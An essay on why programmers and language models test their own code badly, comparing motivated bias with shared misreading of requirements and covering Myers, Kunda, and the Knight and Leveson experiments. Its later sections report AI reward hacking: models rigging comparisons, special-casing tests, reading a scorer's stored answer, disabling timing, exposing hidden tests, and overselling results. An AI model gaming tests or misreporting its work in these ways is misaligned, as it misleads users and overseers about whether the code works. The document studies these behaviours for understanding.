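# Why authors test their own code badly: wanting it to pass or misreading the requirement

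## Two explanations for why authors test their own code badly

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking the results against what the program should do. Programmers are usually the first to test their own code, but textbooks have long advised against making them the only testers. The best-known source of that advice is Glenford Myers's book *The Art of Software Testing* (1979). The second of the ten testing principles in its third edition (Myers, Badgett and Sandler, 2012) is that "a programmer should avoid attempting to test his or her own program."

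Programmers may test their own code badly because they want it to pass, and that wish may shape the tests. Or they may have misread what the program should do and put the same misreading into both the code and the tests. Either way, a faulty program passes every test its author wrote. The difference matters because a programmer who has misread the request can sincerely hunt for errors and still find none, so advice to try harder would not help. Language models now write both programs and their tests, and the same two explanations compete there too.

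### Myers's two reasons

Myers and colleagues put the programmer's reluctance first and give it most of the space. They compare the programmer to a writer proofreading his or her own work, who knows what the text should say and so reads past the mistakes, and who doesn't much want to find them. The book doesn't separate these two reasons, though the first is about attention and the second about desire. Someone who has just built a program must also change attitude and try to break it, which the book likens to stripping wallpaper one hung oneself. They add that a programmer may avoid finding errors, without noticing it, for fear of how peers, a supervisor or a client might react.

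Earlier in the same chapter, Myers and colleagues argue that people's goals influence which test data they choose. Someone trying to show that a program has no errors will tend, without meaning to, to pick data that is unlikely to make it fail, while someone trying to show that it has errors will pick data that is more likely to. For this reason they define testing as running a program with the intent of finding errors. On this account, wanting the code to pass does most of its damage when the author chooses inputs, but they say it can also affect how the author reads the output. A tester who has not written down the right answer in advance may accept a plausible wrong one because of "the eye seeing what it wants to see."

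*The Art of Software Testing* devotes two sentences to misunderstanding, which it calls "a second significant problem". A programmer may introduce errors by misunderstanding the specification, and will then probably carry the same misunderstanding into the tests. This can happen regardless of how the programmer feels about the code. The 2004 second edition gives both reasons in nearly the same words, so the distinction is not a late addition. The passage presents both as practical wisdom and cites no experiment for either, so it doesn't establish how much bad testing each one accounts for.

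The principle is also milder than its wording suggests. Myers and colleagues claim only that testing goes better when someone else does it, and they exempt debugging (correcting errors that someone has already found), which they think the original programmer does more efficiently. The Register's *Rules of Thumb (sometimes) considered harmful* (2005) accepts the point about misunderstanding but warns against applying the rule strictly, because if programmers test nothing, the quality assurance team runs out of time on silly errors before reaching the complicated ones. *Myers' testing principles* (2015), a set of course slides from the University of Auckland, asks how likely an independent tester is to have an accurate idea of what the customer wants. An outsider has less reason to want the program to pass but can still misread the specification.

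### What a test consists of

A test has two parts, an input and an *expected output*, which is the answer the test's author says the program should give. Software engineers call the source of that answer the test oracle. Ideally the answer comes from the *requirement*, which is what the person who asked for the program intends it to do. The written specification can differ from the requirement, since people often write down less than they mean, or something slightly different.

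Most inputs do not reveal most faults. Myers and colleagues give the example of a program that should check whether two numbers, *a* and *b*, differ by less than a small amount *c*. The programmer compares *c* with *a* − *b* and forgets to take the absolute value. If *c* = 1, *a* = 5 and *b* = 3, the program computes 2, which is not less than 1, and correctly reports that the numbers are not close. If *a* = 3 and *b* = 5 instead, it computes −2, which is less than 1, and wrongly reports that they are close. The second pair is a *revealing input*, meaning one on which the faulty program behaves differently from a correct one. A tester could execute every line of this program without using a revealing input.

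To find a fault, a test needs both an input that reveals it and the correct expected output. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) count a fault as "triggered" when a test makes the faulty program and a correct reference program give different outputs, regardless of the output the test's author expected. They count it as "detected" only when the test fails on the faulty program and passes on the correct one.

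A little notation helps here. Write *f*(*x*) for what the program returns on input *x*, *r*(*x*) for what the requirement demands, and *e* for the expected output in the test. The test passes when *f*(*x*) = *e*. Now take a faulty program that passes all the tests written for it, which is a *false pass*. Every one of those tests must fall into one of two groups:

- The input is not revealing, so *f*(*x*) = *r*(*x*). The expected output is then correct, and the test could not have caught the fault.
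- The input is revealing, so *f*(*x*) ≠ *r*(*x*). Since the test passed anyway, *e* must equal *f*(*x*), and the expected output is wrong in exactly the way the program is wrong.

A false pass can only come from missing inputs, wrong expected outputs, or both. If a test uses an input that would reveal the bug but expects an output that matches neither the program nor the requirement, the test fails. It therefore can't be part of a false pass, although the failure may mislead whoever looks into it.

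Incorrect code can pass its tests even when the tester is neither biased nor confused. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) replaced human-written changes in open-source projects with changes written by language models and ran the projects' existing test suites. Manual inspection of all 212 changes showed that a high pass rate did not guarantee correct code. In some cases the model had returned the code unchanged, in one instance while stating confidently that it had fixed the bug. The models had not written the test suites, so no bias or misreading on their part could have shaped the tests. The tests were too weak, which is a reason for caution before attributing a false pass to the code's author.

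### The discount example

Suppose a shop's pricing program must meet the requirement "orders of 50 items or more get 10% off". The programmer writes `> 50` instead of `>= 50`, so the program gives the discount to orders of more than 50 items. An order of exactly 50 items is the only input that reveals the mistake.

Consider two programmers who each end up with this code. The *misreader* believes that "more than 50" is what the shop wants. Being careful, the misreader tests the boundary, and writes a test with full price as the expected output for 50 items. The *motivated author* has read the requirement correctly but suspects that something may be wrong at 50, would rather not find out, and tests only 10 and 100. With items at $2 each, the two sets of tests look like this:

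| Items ordered | Price under the requirement | Price from the code | Misreader's expected output | Motivated author's expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| 50 | $90 | $100 | $100 | no test |
| 100 | $180 | $180 | $180 | $180 |

Both suites pass. The misreader's suite contains the revealing input but has the wrong expected output for it. This is an instance of *shared misunderstanding*, in which one misreading of the requirement appears in both the code and its tests. The motivated author's expected outputs are all correct, but the suite leaves out the revealing input. This is *motivated bias*, testing badly because one wants the code to pass, whether or not one is aware of the wish. The author in the example has a conscious suspicion, but Myers and colleagues mostly have in mind people who avoid revealing tests without knowing it.

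The test suite alone can't show whether an author misread the requirement or wanted the code to pass. A wrong expected output for 50 items suggests a misreading, and a missing test for 50 items suggests the author wanted the code to pass, but either cause can produce either suite. An author who misread the requirement may never test 50 items, perhaps out of haste or because 10 and 100 seemed like enough. An author who wanted the code to pass may run it on 50 items, see $100, and write that down as the expected output without going back to the requirement. Taking an expected output from what the code does is called *copying from the code*.

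An author can also miss a test case by chance. One who picks ten order sizes at random between 1 and 100 will miss 50 about 90% of the time (0.99 to the power of 10 is roughly 0.90), even without wanting the code to pass or misreading the requirement. Few people choose test inputs at random, and a trained tester goes straight to the boundary, so a missing test at 50 is some evidence that more than chance is involved. But it's weak evidence about motive, and a passing suite is even weaker evidence because both explanations predict a pass.

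The two causes can act together, since someone who has misread the shop's request may also be anxious for the code to pass. Lack of skill or time also produces bad tests. Myers and colleagues report that highly qualified professional programmers score on average only 7.8 out of 14 on an exercise in writing tests for a simple program that classifies triangles. They also name tight deadlines as a reason developers skip all but the most obvious testing.

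### Why the question arises for language models

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on everything in the model's context, including the request and whatever the model has written so far. The same model can write a pricing function and then write tests for it. Konstantinou and colleagues give two reasons to expect the same error in both. The model is likely to rely on the same assumptions each time it interprets the task, and once it has written faulty code, that code is part of the context from which it generates the tests. A *fresh context*, a new session in which the model sees the requirement but not its earlier code or conversation, removes the second reason. It may not remove the first, because a model that tends to read "50 or more" as "more than 50" may do so again.

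Models now do much of this work as coding agents, which edit files, run commands, look at the results and try again. According to *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), these agents run test frameworks as they work and stop when they consider the task complete, so a false pass can end the work as well as mislead a reader. How often they produce *self-written tests*, tests by the same person or model that wrote the code, varies widely. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined runs by six leading models of late 2025 on the same 500 software issues. The prompt recommended testing edge cases but left the decision to the model. GPT-5.2 created test files on 2.4% of the issues, Claude Opus 4.5 on 83.6% and MiniMax M2 on 98.6%. The files contained more statements that print a value than assertions that check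 one. A printed value with no expected output beside it isn't a complete test in Myers's sense, and whoever reads the printout has to decide afterwards whether it looks right.

The argument so far mostly supports shared misunderstanding, but *reinforcement learning* (RL) is a reason to take motivated bias seriously as well. RL is a kind of training that makes a model's outputs more likely when they earn a higher numerical reward. For coding tasks, the reward often comes from tests. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes the process: the model attempts a task, a test suite runs on the result, and the pass or fail becomes the reward. When an incorrect solution passes, training reinforces the incorrect behaviour. If the training suite for the discount task tested only 10 and 100, code with `> 50` would earn the same reward as code with `>= 50`. The paper distinguishes passes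 like this, which arise passively from weak tests, from passes that a model obtains by actively exploiting a weakness in the set-up, such as by finding the reference solution online.

Whether or not a model can want anything, motivated bias in a model can mean a learned tendency to write tests that its code will pass, even when it has the requirement right. RL could plausibly produce this tendency, depending largely on whose tests set the reward. These may be the model's own tests or *held-out tests*, which someone else wrote and the model cannot see. *CodeLift* (2026), for instance, bases its RL reward on a separate set of reference tests and never on the results of the model's own tests. Under that arrangement, a model gains nothing directly by skipping the order of 50 in its own tests, and it may lose reward if the reference tests include one.

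## The case that authors want their code to pass

Gerald Weinberg argued in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971), eight years before the first edition of Myers's book, that programmers are reluctant to find their own mistakes because they can come to see a program as an extension of their ego. Such a programmer, he wrote in a passage that Alex Groce quotes in a review of the book, will try to prove the program correct instead of trying to find all its errors, and will overlook errors that anyone else would find glaring. Weinberg also wrote that the human eye has "an almost infinite capacity for not seeing what it does not ..." according to *RISE*, a page of quotations from the book.

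Weinberg's explanation draws on cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's name for the discomfort of holding two beliefs that clash. "I am a good programmer" clashes with "my program is full of errors", and a programmer can relieve the discomfort either by fixing the program or by failing to notice the errors. Weinberg adds that all programmers know the symptoms, but in other people. If he is right, asking programmers whether they are biased won't help much, because the biased ones could sincerely say no.

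Groce, a computer scientist at Northern Arizona University, thinks that not wanting the code to be wrong may be the main threat to testing one's own work. But he also describes Weinberg's book as provisional, with many opinions supported by informal experiments and anecdotes. Programmers who want their code to be right have a good reason to find its errors before a customer does, so Weinberg has to explain how that wish could make them test badly without noticing.

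### How a wish can steer reasoning

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviews experiments on how people's wishes affect their conclusions, and proposes a mechanism that could explain why authors who want their code to pass test it badly. Kunda distinguished *accuracy goals*, where a person wants the right answer, from *directional goals*, where a person wants a particular answer. People with an accuracy goal use the memories and rules of inference that seem most appropriate, while people with a directional goal use those most likely to give the answer they want.

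Kunda argues that people with a directional goal still try to be rational, and believe what they want to "only to the extent that reason permits." They look for a justification that would convince a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they find one. They don't notice that the search is biased, because each memory they retrieve may be true and each rule they apply may be sound. Nor do they notice that they could have justified the opposite conclusion in the same way.

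Experiments by Kunda, Sanitioso and Fong show both the bias and its limit. They led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was, then asked them for memories that showed how introverted or extraverted they were. People who thought introversion was desirable tended to produce introverted memories first, and produced more of them. A related experiment used people who were already introverts or extraverts. Both groups shifted towards whichever trait they believed was desirable, but the extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did.

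Critics in the 1970s argued that findings of this kind never require a motive. People may reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions look plausible given what they already believe. Similarly, a programmer whose code has usually worked has grounds to expect that it works this time, and may test it lightly without wanting it to pass. Kunda's best reply comes from research on dissonance, in which people change their attitudes to match something they have just said or done. They do this only when they feel aroused and can't attribute the arousal to another source, which is hard to explain by expectation alone. This is evidence that motives can bias reasoning in general, but it doesn't show how much of the light testing in software comes from motive and how much from ordinary confidence.

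Kunda also reviews attempts to make people more careful. Several biases shrank when people expected to have to justify their judgements to others, but only if they learned this before seeing the information. If the same holds for testing, a manager who asks for rigour once the programmer already believes in the code may be too late. Kunda argues that accuracy goals reduce bias only when people have a better way of reasoning available, and can make reasoning worse when they don't. An author who has misread the requirement similarly has no better reading to work from.

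### From choosing inputs to deciding to stop

The pricing program's motivated author knows that orders of 50 items or more should get 10% off but has written `> 50`, and would rather not find out what the program does with an order of exactly 50. Kunda's mechanism can affect the testing at four points.

When choosing test inputs, the author easily thinks of small and large orders but not of the off-by-one mistake in last year's project. The author can justify the choice by pointing out that most real orders are nowhere near 50. Leaving out a test requires so little justification that the limit Kunda describes hardly applies. Her evidence is thinner on this point, however, because picking a test input is a choice of what information to look at, and she set aside studies of how motives affect such choices unless the choices seemed to reflect biased reasoning.

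If the author does test 50, the words "50 items or more" make it hard to justify full price as the expected output. Wanting the code to pass can influence the expected output more when the requirement is vague. Had the shop written "discount for bulk orders (50+)", the author could have read it as "more than 50", which the code satisfies. Kunda cites a parallel finding by Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg that people rate themselves above average more readily on ambiguous traits than on clearly defined ones. So authors who want their code to pass will probably leave out revealing inputs most of the time, and write wrong expected outputs mainly where the requirement is ambiguous.

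Suppose the author tests 50, expects $90 and gets $100. Either the code or the test could be wrong, so it's reasonable to check both. Bias comes in if the author questions tests only when they fail, and doesn't reread the requirement when the test at 100 passes. Over time, the author corrects mistaken tests that fail but leaves mistaken tests that pass in the suite.

Testers have to stop somewhere, and passing tests give them an excuse to stop. Kunda describes a theory by Arie Kruglanski and colleagues that people's goals affect when their reasoning "freezes", so they stop considering alternatives once they have an answer they like. An author who keeps working while any test fails and stops as soon as they all pass will finish with a passing suite whether or not the code is correct.

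Small biases at these points add up. To catch a fault, an author must choose an input that reveals it, state the correct expected output and accept the failure as real. Suppose an author who wants the code to pass is 80% as likely as a neutral tester to get each of these right, and the three are independent. That author would catch about half as many faults as the neutral tester (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51), even though no single decision looks unreasonable.

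### Motivated reasoning in a trained model

Kunda defines a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and deliberately leaves open how a mind represents it. This makes it easier to ask whether her account could apply to a language model. It could apply even if the model took no pride in its code, as long as training left the model with a tendency towards one conclusion and its reasoning shifted towards that conclusion when the instructions called for another.

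Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested this with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They used RL to train five copies, each towards a different preference. One learned to comply with harmful requests. The others each learned to give one kind of advice: take the safe option, take the risky option, take a smaller reward now, or wait for a larger one later. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 answers to every training question, reasoning step by step before each answer. The researchers labelled the highest-scoring answer as good and the lowest as bad, and trained the model on these pairs.

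They then gave each model about 60 new questions along with a "constitution", a list of principles opposed to its training. The copy trained to recommend immediate rewards, for example, received principles favouring long-term benefit. As training went on, the models followed their constitutions less and less, and in their reasoning they increasingly distorted the principles to fit the trained answer. One model recommended the immediate reward despite a principle about creating long-term value, arguing that "I may not even need it in a year."

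To measure this, Howe and Carroll had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, read the reasoning and score it from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). They told it to look for signs such as logical jumps and vague statements. One of the researchers scored 50 cases by hand, matching the model's score exactly on 27 and to within one point on 46. Average scores rose steadily over the ten rounds in all five settings, and fully genuine reasoning declined at about the same pace as obedience to the constitution.

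Of the two models trained on risk, the one trained towards safety made excuses for safe advice when told to take risks, and the one trained towards risk made excuses for risky advice when told to be safe. A general preference for caution can't explain both. But the objection from the 1970s still has some force, because training may have changed what the model treats as good advice. Its arguments would then reflect a belief rather than a wish, and it isn't clear that there is a sharp line between the two in a model.

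The prompt also made motivated reasoning more likely, because for the four kinds of advice it told the model to say what it thought the right answer was before going through the principles. When Howe and Carroll dropped that step, the models complied more on average, but in most settings compliance still fell over training and motivated reasoning still rose, though less smoothly. They ran each experiment once, on one small model, and none of the tasks involved code. The equivalent for testing would be a model trained with RL to get passing results and then told to look for faults.

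### Passing tests that contradict the requirement

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides evidence from coding tasks in which no honest solution can pass. It takes existing programming problems and changes the tests to contradict the written description. The "one-off" version changes a single expected output. For the pricing program, this would mean keeping the requirement but changing the expected price of 100 items from $180 to $175. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that expects a different result for the same input, so no ordinary program can pass both.

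Each version had 103 hard contest-style programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 SWE-bench issues, which come from real open-source projects. For the project issues, Zhong and colleagues checked that the known correct solution failed the altered tests, and discarded tasks where it didn't. The models could see and edit the tests. The prompt told them not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if any test was inconsistent with the description. Zhong and colleagues count every pass as cheating.

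GPT-5, the most capable model they tried, passed 76% of the one-off project issues (about 265 of 349) and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. One conflicting task required a single value to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 created an object that counts as equal to any string. Other solutions checked for a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or counted the test's calls to the function and changed the result on later calls.

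One objection is that the model may take the tests to be the real requirement. In ordinary software work, tests are often more precise than the description, so a programmer may sensibly follow the tests when the two conflict. Zhong and colleagues give an example where this could have happened. The task was to make Django, a web framework, stop using an outdated option name, but the altered test required the outdated name to take precedence when both names were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and gave "backward compatibility" as the reason. Zhong and colleagues say it's unclear whether the model made up this justification on purpose or misunderstood the task.

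The effect of wording supports the objection to some extent. The looser prompts did not tell models what to do if a test was wrong, and the loosest told them to follow the description and also pass all the tests. Zhong and colleagues also tried giving models a way out, a phrase they could submit to hand a flawed task to a human. The results for GPT-5 on the conflicting tasks were:

| Tasks | Change | Cheating rate before | Cheating rate after |
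|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problems | Looser prompt replaced by the strictest | 92% | 1% |
| Project issues | Looser prompt replaced by a strict one | 66% | 54% |
| Project issues | Way out added to the strict prompt | 54% | 9% |

On the contest problems, most of GPT-5's cheating came from unclear instructions about what to do when the description and tests disagreed. A model with a strong drive to pass should have kept cheating under the strict prompt. The project issues are harder to explain this way. GPT-5 still passed more than half of them when clearly told to stop, and the conflicting tests could not all have been what anyone really wanted. Giving it an accepted way out cut the rate from 54% to 9%, which suggests that it cheated largely because it had no other accepted way to finish. That looks more like pressure to return something that passes than attachment to its own code. The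 way out also cut the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, but it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

The overall rates also include behaviour that may not show a tendency to put passing ahead of the requirement. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests, which can make a test more accurate. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed an assertion and explained in a comment that Python classes could not behave as the test required. This broke the instruction not to change the tests, but it seems to have corrected a false expected output. Programs that recognise a test or rig a comparison are better evidence of the tendency. On the one-off project issues, OpenAI's models mostly cheated by recognising the test, so GPT-5's 76% is harder to dismiss than the Claude figures.

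Zhong and colleagues found that the easier the original task was, the more often models cheated on its impossible version. This makes it unlikely that the models cheated mainly because they couldn't work out what the task required.

### Asking a model whether it did what the user wanted

If a model games a test because it has misread the requirement, it should say that its solution is what the user wanted. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do, asked OpenAI's o3 whether its solutions were what the user wanted. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* defines reward hacking as getting a high score by exploiting the scoring or the set-up instead of solving the problem. METR found it in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs on HCAST, a larger set made up mostly of software tasks. On one RE-Bench task o3 did it in all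 21 runs. METR suggests that the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function there, though those tasks may also be harder.

In one case, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3's program searched the scoring system's memory for the answer the scorer had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled the step that let the scorer time the work. METR then asked o3 10 times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

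An answer given afterwards doesn't prove that o3 was considering the user's intention while it wrote the program, since the question itself may have prompted the comparison. But it does show that o3 could tell what the user wanted, so an inability to understand the task isn't the explanation. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its behaviour was what the user wanted, and those cases fit a misreading better. METR also found runs in which o3 wrongly assumed that a contest's answers were stored somewhere and wrote code to read them. METR counted these as reward hacking, but acknowledged that it's unclear whether looking for answers that don't exist is cheating.

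METR also tested whether telling o3 not to reward hack would stop it. On the task where every earlier run had involved reward hacking, METR ran each of five prompts 20 times and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to hack. The rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat", 70% with "Please do not reward hack", and 95% when the prompt asked o3 to use only methods the designer likely intended. With 20 runs per prompt, a gap of 10 percentage points is only two runs, so the differences are too small to rank the prompts. But plainly stating what the user wanted was not enough to stop o3 from planning to hack, in contrast to GPT-5's behaviour on the contest problems in ImpossibleBench.

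People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one who had used the kind of hack it saw from models. It adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and that a few did. Open cheating also differs from what Weinberg and Kunda describe, in which authors fool themselves. When o3 writes that its program doesn't do what the user wanted, there is no illusion of objectivity. The cheating still fits motivated bias as defined here, which doesn't depend on whether the author is aware of it.

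### How common test gaming is in 2026

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026, and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run on the same set-up, though its post gives no rate. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the contents of a hidden test suite. On another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

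The cheating was frequent enough to make METR's main measurement unreliable. That measurement is a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR regards neither figure as robust, and believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself acknowledged instances of the model cheating on tasks, in the system card released with the model.

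Other developers' models do it too. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. It also cites a study by the coding company Cursor, which had a model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from finding a known answer. Copying a known answer often produces correct code, so the 63% is weak evidence of whether a model is willing to pass with wrong code.

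These rates come from very different tasks, and the choice of task matters a lot. In METR's 2025 report, the same model's rate was 0.7% on one set of tasks and 30% on another. The studies that Rogero reviews also disagree about whether more capable models game tests more often. A benchmark by Kunvar Thaman provides evidence closer to Kunda's mechanism than these overall rates do. In 72% of its reward-hacking episodes, the model's reasoning included an explicit rationale, and Thaman suggests that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

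### From gaming tests to writing weak ones

In ImpossibleBench and in METR's evaluations, someone other than the model wrote the tests or the scoring, and gaming those differs from writing weak tests of one's own. A model has to do something visible to pass an impossible test, such as rewriting a comparison, but it can get a false pass from its own tests just by not testing the order of 50.

This arguably strengthens the case. A model that rigs a comparison despite explicit instructions not to would plausibly also leave out an awkward input when nobody has told it to include one. Leaving out the input breaks no rule and is easy to justify, so by Kunda's reasoning it should be more common than rigging the comparison.

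But a model whose success depends on hidden tests has a reason to test its own code hard first. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, so the cheating they measured depends on the tests being visible. To find out whether models also go easy on their own code, researchers would need to directly compare how models test it with how they test other people's.

Ordinary coding sessions are a closer parallel, because there is often no external score and the user relies on the model's own account of its work. Rogero cites an August 2026 study by Transluce, an AI research organisation, that looked for "overselling" (false claims of success) and attempts to weaken monitoring or review. It found high rates of both in transcripts of real sessions, and rated nearly 2% as severe. If a model reports that a pricing program works when the program overcharges for 50 items, the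 model may be claiming a success it has reason to doubt. Or it may have misread "50 or more" as "more than 50", written a test with the same mistake, and reported the result accurately as far as it could tell.

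## The case that code and tests repeat one misreading

Suppose an author writing a shop's pricing program misreads a discount for "50 items or more" as one for "more than 50". If the shop pays the author for every fault found, the author has a reason to look for faults but still expects full price for 50 items, so every test still passes.

Effort doesn't expose a misreading because the author derives both the code and the expected output from it. Let *m*(*x*) be the output the author believes the requirement specifies for input *x*. If the author coded that belief correctly, the program returns *f*(*x*) = *m*(*x*). The expected output is also *e* = *m*(*x*). Then *f*(*x*) = *e* on every input, and the author could test every order size from 1 to a million without seeing a failure.

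Tests written by the code's author can therefore catch slips, where the code doesn't do what the author intended, but they can't catch the author's misreading of the requirement.

This argument assumes that authors write tests from what they believe the shop asked for, without rereading its words. Someone who rereads the sentence to work out the price of 50 items may notice "or more". A second reading will probably correct a passing lapse, but it will probably repeat a mistake that something about the task leads people to make. One way to find out which kind of mistake is more common is to give the same task to many people working independently and see whether they make the same mistakes.

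### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers of safety-critical systems had a practical reason to run that experiment. In *N-version programming*, separate programmers write versions of a program from one specification, and the system runs them all and takes the majority answer. With three versions, the vote hides a fault in any one of them, as long as two versions rarely fail on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions fail independently.

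Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of the program and students at the University of California, Irvine wrote eighteen. Each version had to read simulated radar reflections, check 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. They spent an average of 27 hours debugging and testing their own programs, and each program then had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the output with that of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests in an earlier study.

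The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But 1,255 inputs made two or more versions fail, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. Eight versions failed on each of two of those inputs. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs. One Irvine version failed on all 323 of the same inputs, although it failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall.

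Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. They describe two of the shared ones:

- Four programmers compared the cosines of angles when the specification called for comparing the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but in borderline cases they can give different answers when the computer keeps only a limited number of digits.
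- More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle they form at one of the points. The points lie on a line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and these programmers forgot about 180.

No student had a stake in another student's program, so wanting it to pass can't explain why two programs failed together. Motive could still have contributed indirectly, because if most students avoided awkward inputs when testing their own programs, faults on those inputs would survive in many versions. But the students don't seem to have been overconfident about their code. When Knight and Leveson asked them to estimate its reliability, the median of the 21 estimates was 95%, well below the true average of more than 99.9%.

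The experiment is an imperfect example of shared misreading for another reason. Knight and Leveson blame the first fault on a poor grasp of numerical analysis and the second on a poor grasp of geometry, and they don't think any of the shared faults came from an unclear specification. The programmers understood that they had to compare angles and find straight lines, but they misunderstood the mathematics. A tester with the same gap would probably leave out the 180-degree case, but would be unlikely to claim that three points on a line were not on a line. The experiment therefore shows that people tend to make the same mistakes, of which misreading a requirement is only one kind.

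Knight and Leveson suggest two explanations for the shared faults. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or compilers and testing may remove the mistakes peculiar to one programmer but leave the misconceptions that many programmers have. The argument about *m*(*x*) predicts the second effect, since authors who test their own code remove their slips but not their misunderstandings.

### The critics and the reply

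Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticised the experiment in several papers. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after their first results.

The most serious objection was that UCLA had got a different result. In an experiment with six versions, Avizienis and Lyu found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because two programs can fail on the same input for different reasons. In their own experiment, many of the faults behind joint failures looked unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the programs. They found no evidence that the UCLA group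 had tested for independence. They also pointed to a later NASA experiment with 20 programs, which used methods similar to UCLA's and again found that the versions did not fail independently.

The critics also blamed a casual development process, with too little testing and students working alone on a class project. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that had reported failure rates. Professional experience did not prevent coinciding failures either. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of it, but some of the failures in that participant's program coincided with those in the program of a Virginia student who had none.

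Critics also complained that a six-page specification left the programs little room to differ, compared with UCLA's 64-page one. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA specification was long because it laid down algorithms and data structures, which makes programs more alike. This answer is convincing, but it doesn't show the result would hold for large systems. The programs were only a few hundred lines long, and Knight and Leveson always said their conclusion applied to one application and might not extend to others.

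### Why separate programmers fail together

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Eckhardt and Lee explained mathematically how programs can fail together even when their authors work separately. They illustrate the idea with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, with the two conditions equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails on 25% of tosses. They actually do so on 26% (0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6²), because both are more likely to land tails under the same condition.

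For programs, the condition is the input. Let *t*(*x*) be the fraction of the versions programmers might write that fail on input *x*.

1. Pick a version and an input at random. On input *x* the version fails with probability *t*(*x*), so its overall chance of failing is the average of *t* over all inputs, written E[*t*].
2. Pick a second version separately. On a given input *x*, each fails with probability *t*(*x*) whatever the other does, so both fail with probability *t*(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this is E[*t*²].
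3. The variance of *t*, which measures how unevenly failures are spread over the inputs, is by definition E[*t*²] − (E[*t*])². Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = E[*t*²] = (E[*t*])² + Var(*t*).

If versions failed independently, there would be only the first term, the square of the average. Variance can't be negative, so two randomly chosen versions fail together at least as often as independence predicts. The actual and predicted rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

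Suppose that 2% of inputs each defeat half of all versions, and the rest defeat none. Each version then fails on 1% of inputs (0.02 × 0.5). Two versions fail together on 0.5% of inputs (0.02 × 0.5²), which is fifty times the 0.01% that independence predicts. The table compares this with other ways of spreading the same failure rate:

| Which inputs cause failures | One version fails | Two versions fail together | Compared with independence |
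|---|---|---|---|
| Every input defeats 1% of versions | 1% | 0.01% | the same |
| 10% of inputs each defeat 10% of versions | 1% | 0.1% | 10 times |
| 2% of inputs each defeat half of versions | 1% | 0.5% | 50 times |
| 1% of inputs each defeat every version | 1% | 1% | 100 times |

This derivation assumes only that some inputs are harder than others, not that programmers communicate, copy each other or want a particular result. It also shows why asking more people may not help. If more than half of all versions fail on some input, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong there. If 60% of programmers took "50 or more" to mean "more than 50", a majority vote among programs written by a hundred of them would almost certainly result in full price for 50 items.

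The formula describes the average pair, and a particular pair can fail together less often. For example, two versions that fail on entirely different inputs never fail together. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how *t* varies in practice, so they worked with invented distributions. Knight and Leveson's experiment produced about ten times as many joint failures as independence predicts, which suggests that *t* can vary a lot.

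### From two programs to a program and its tests

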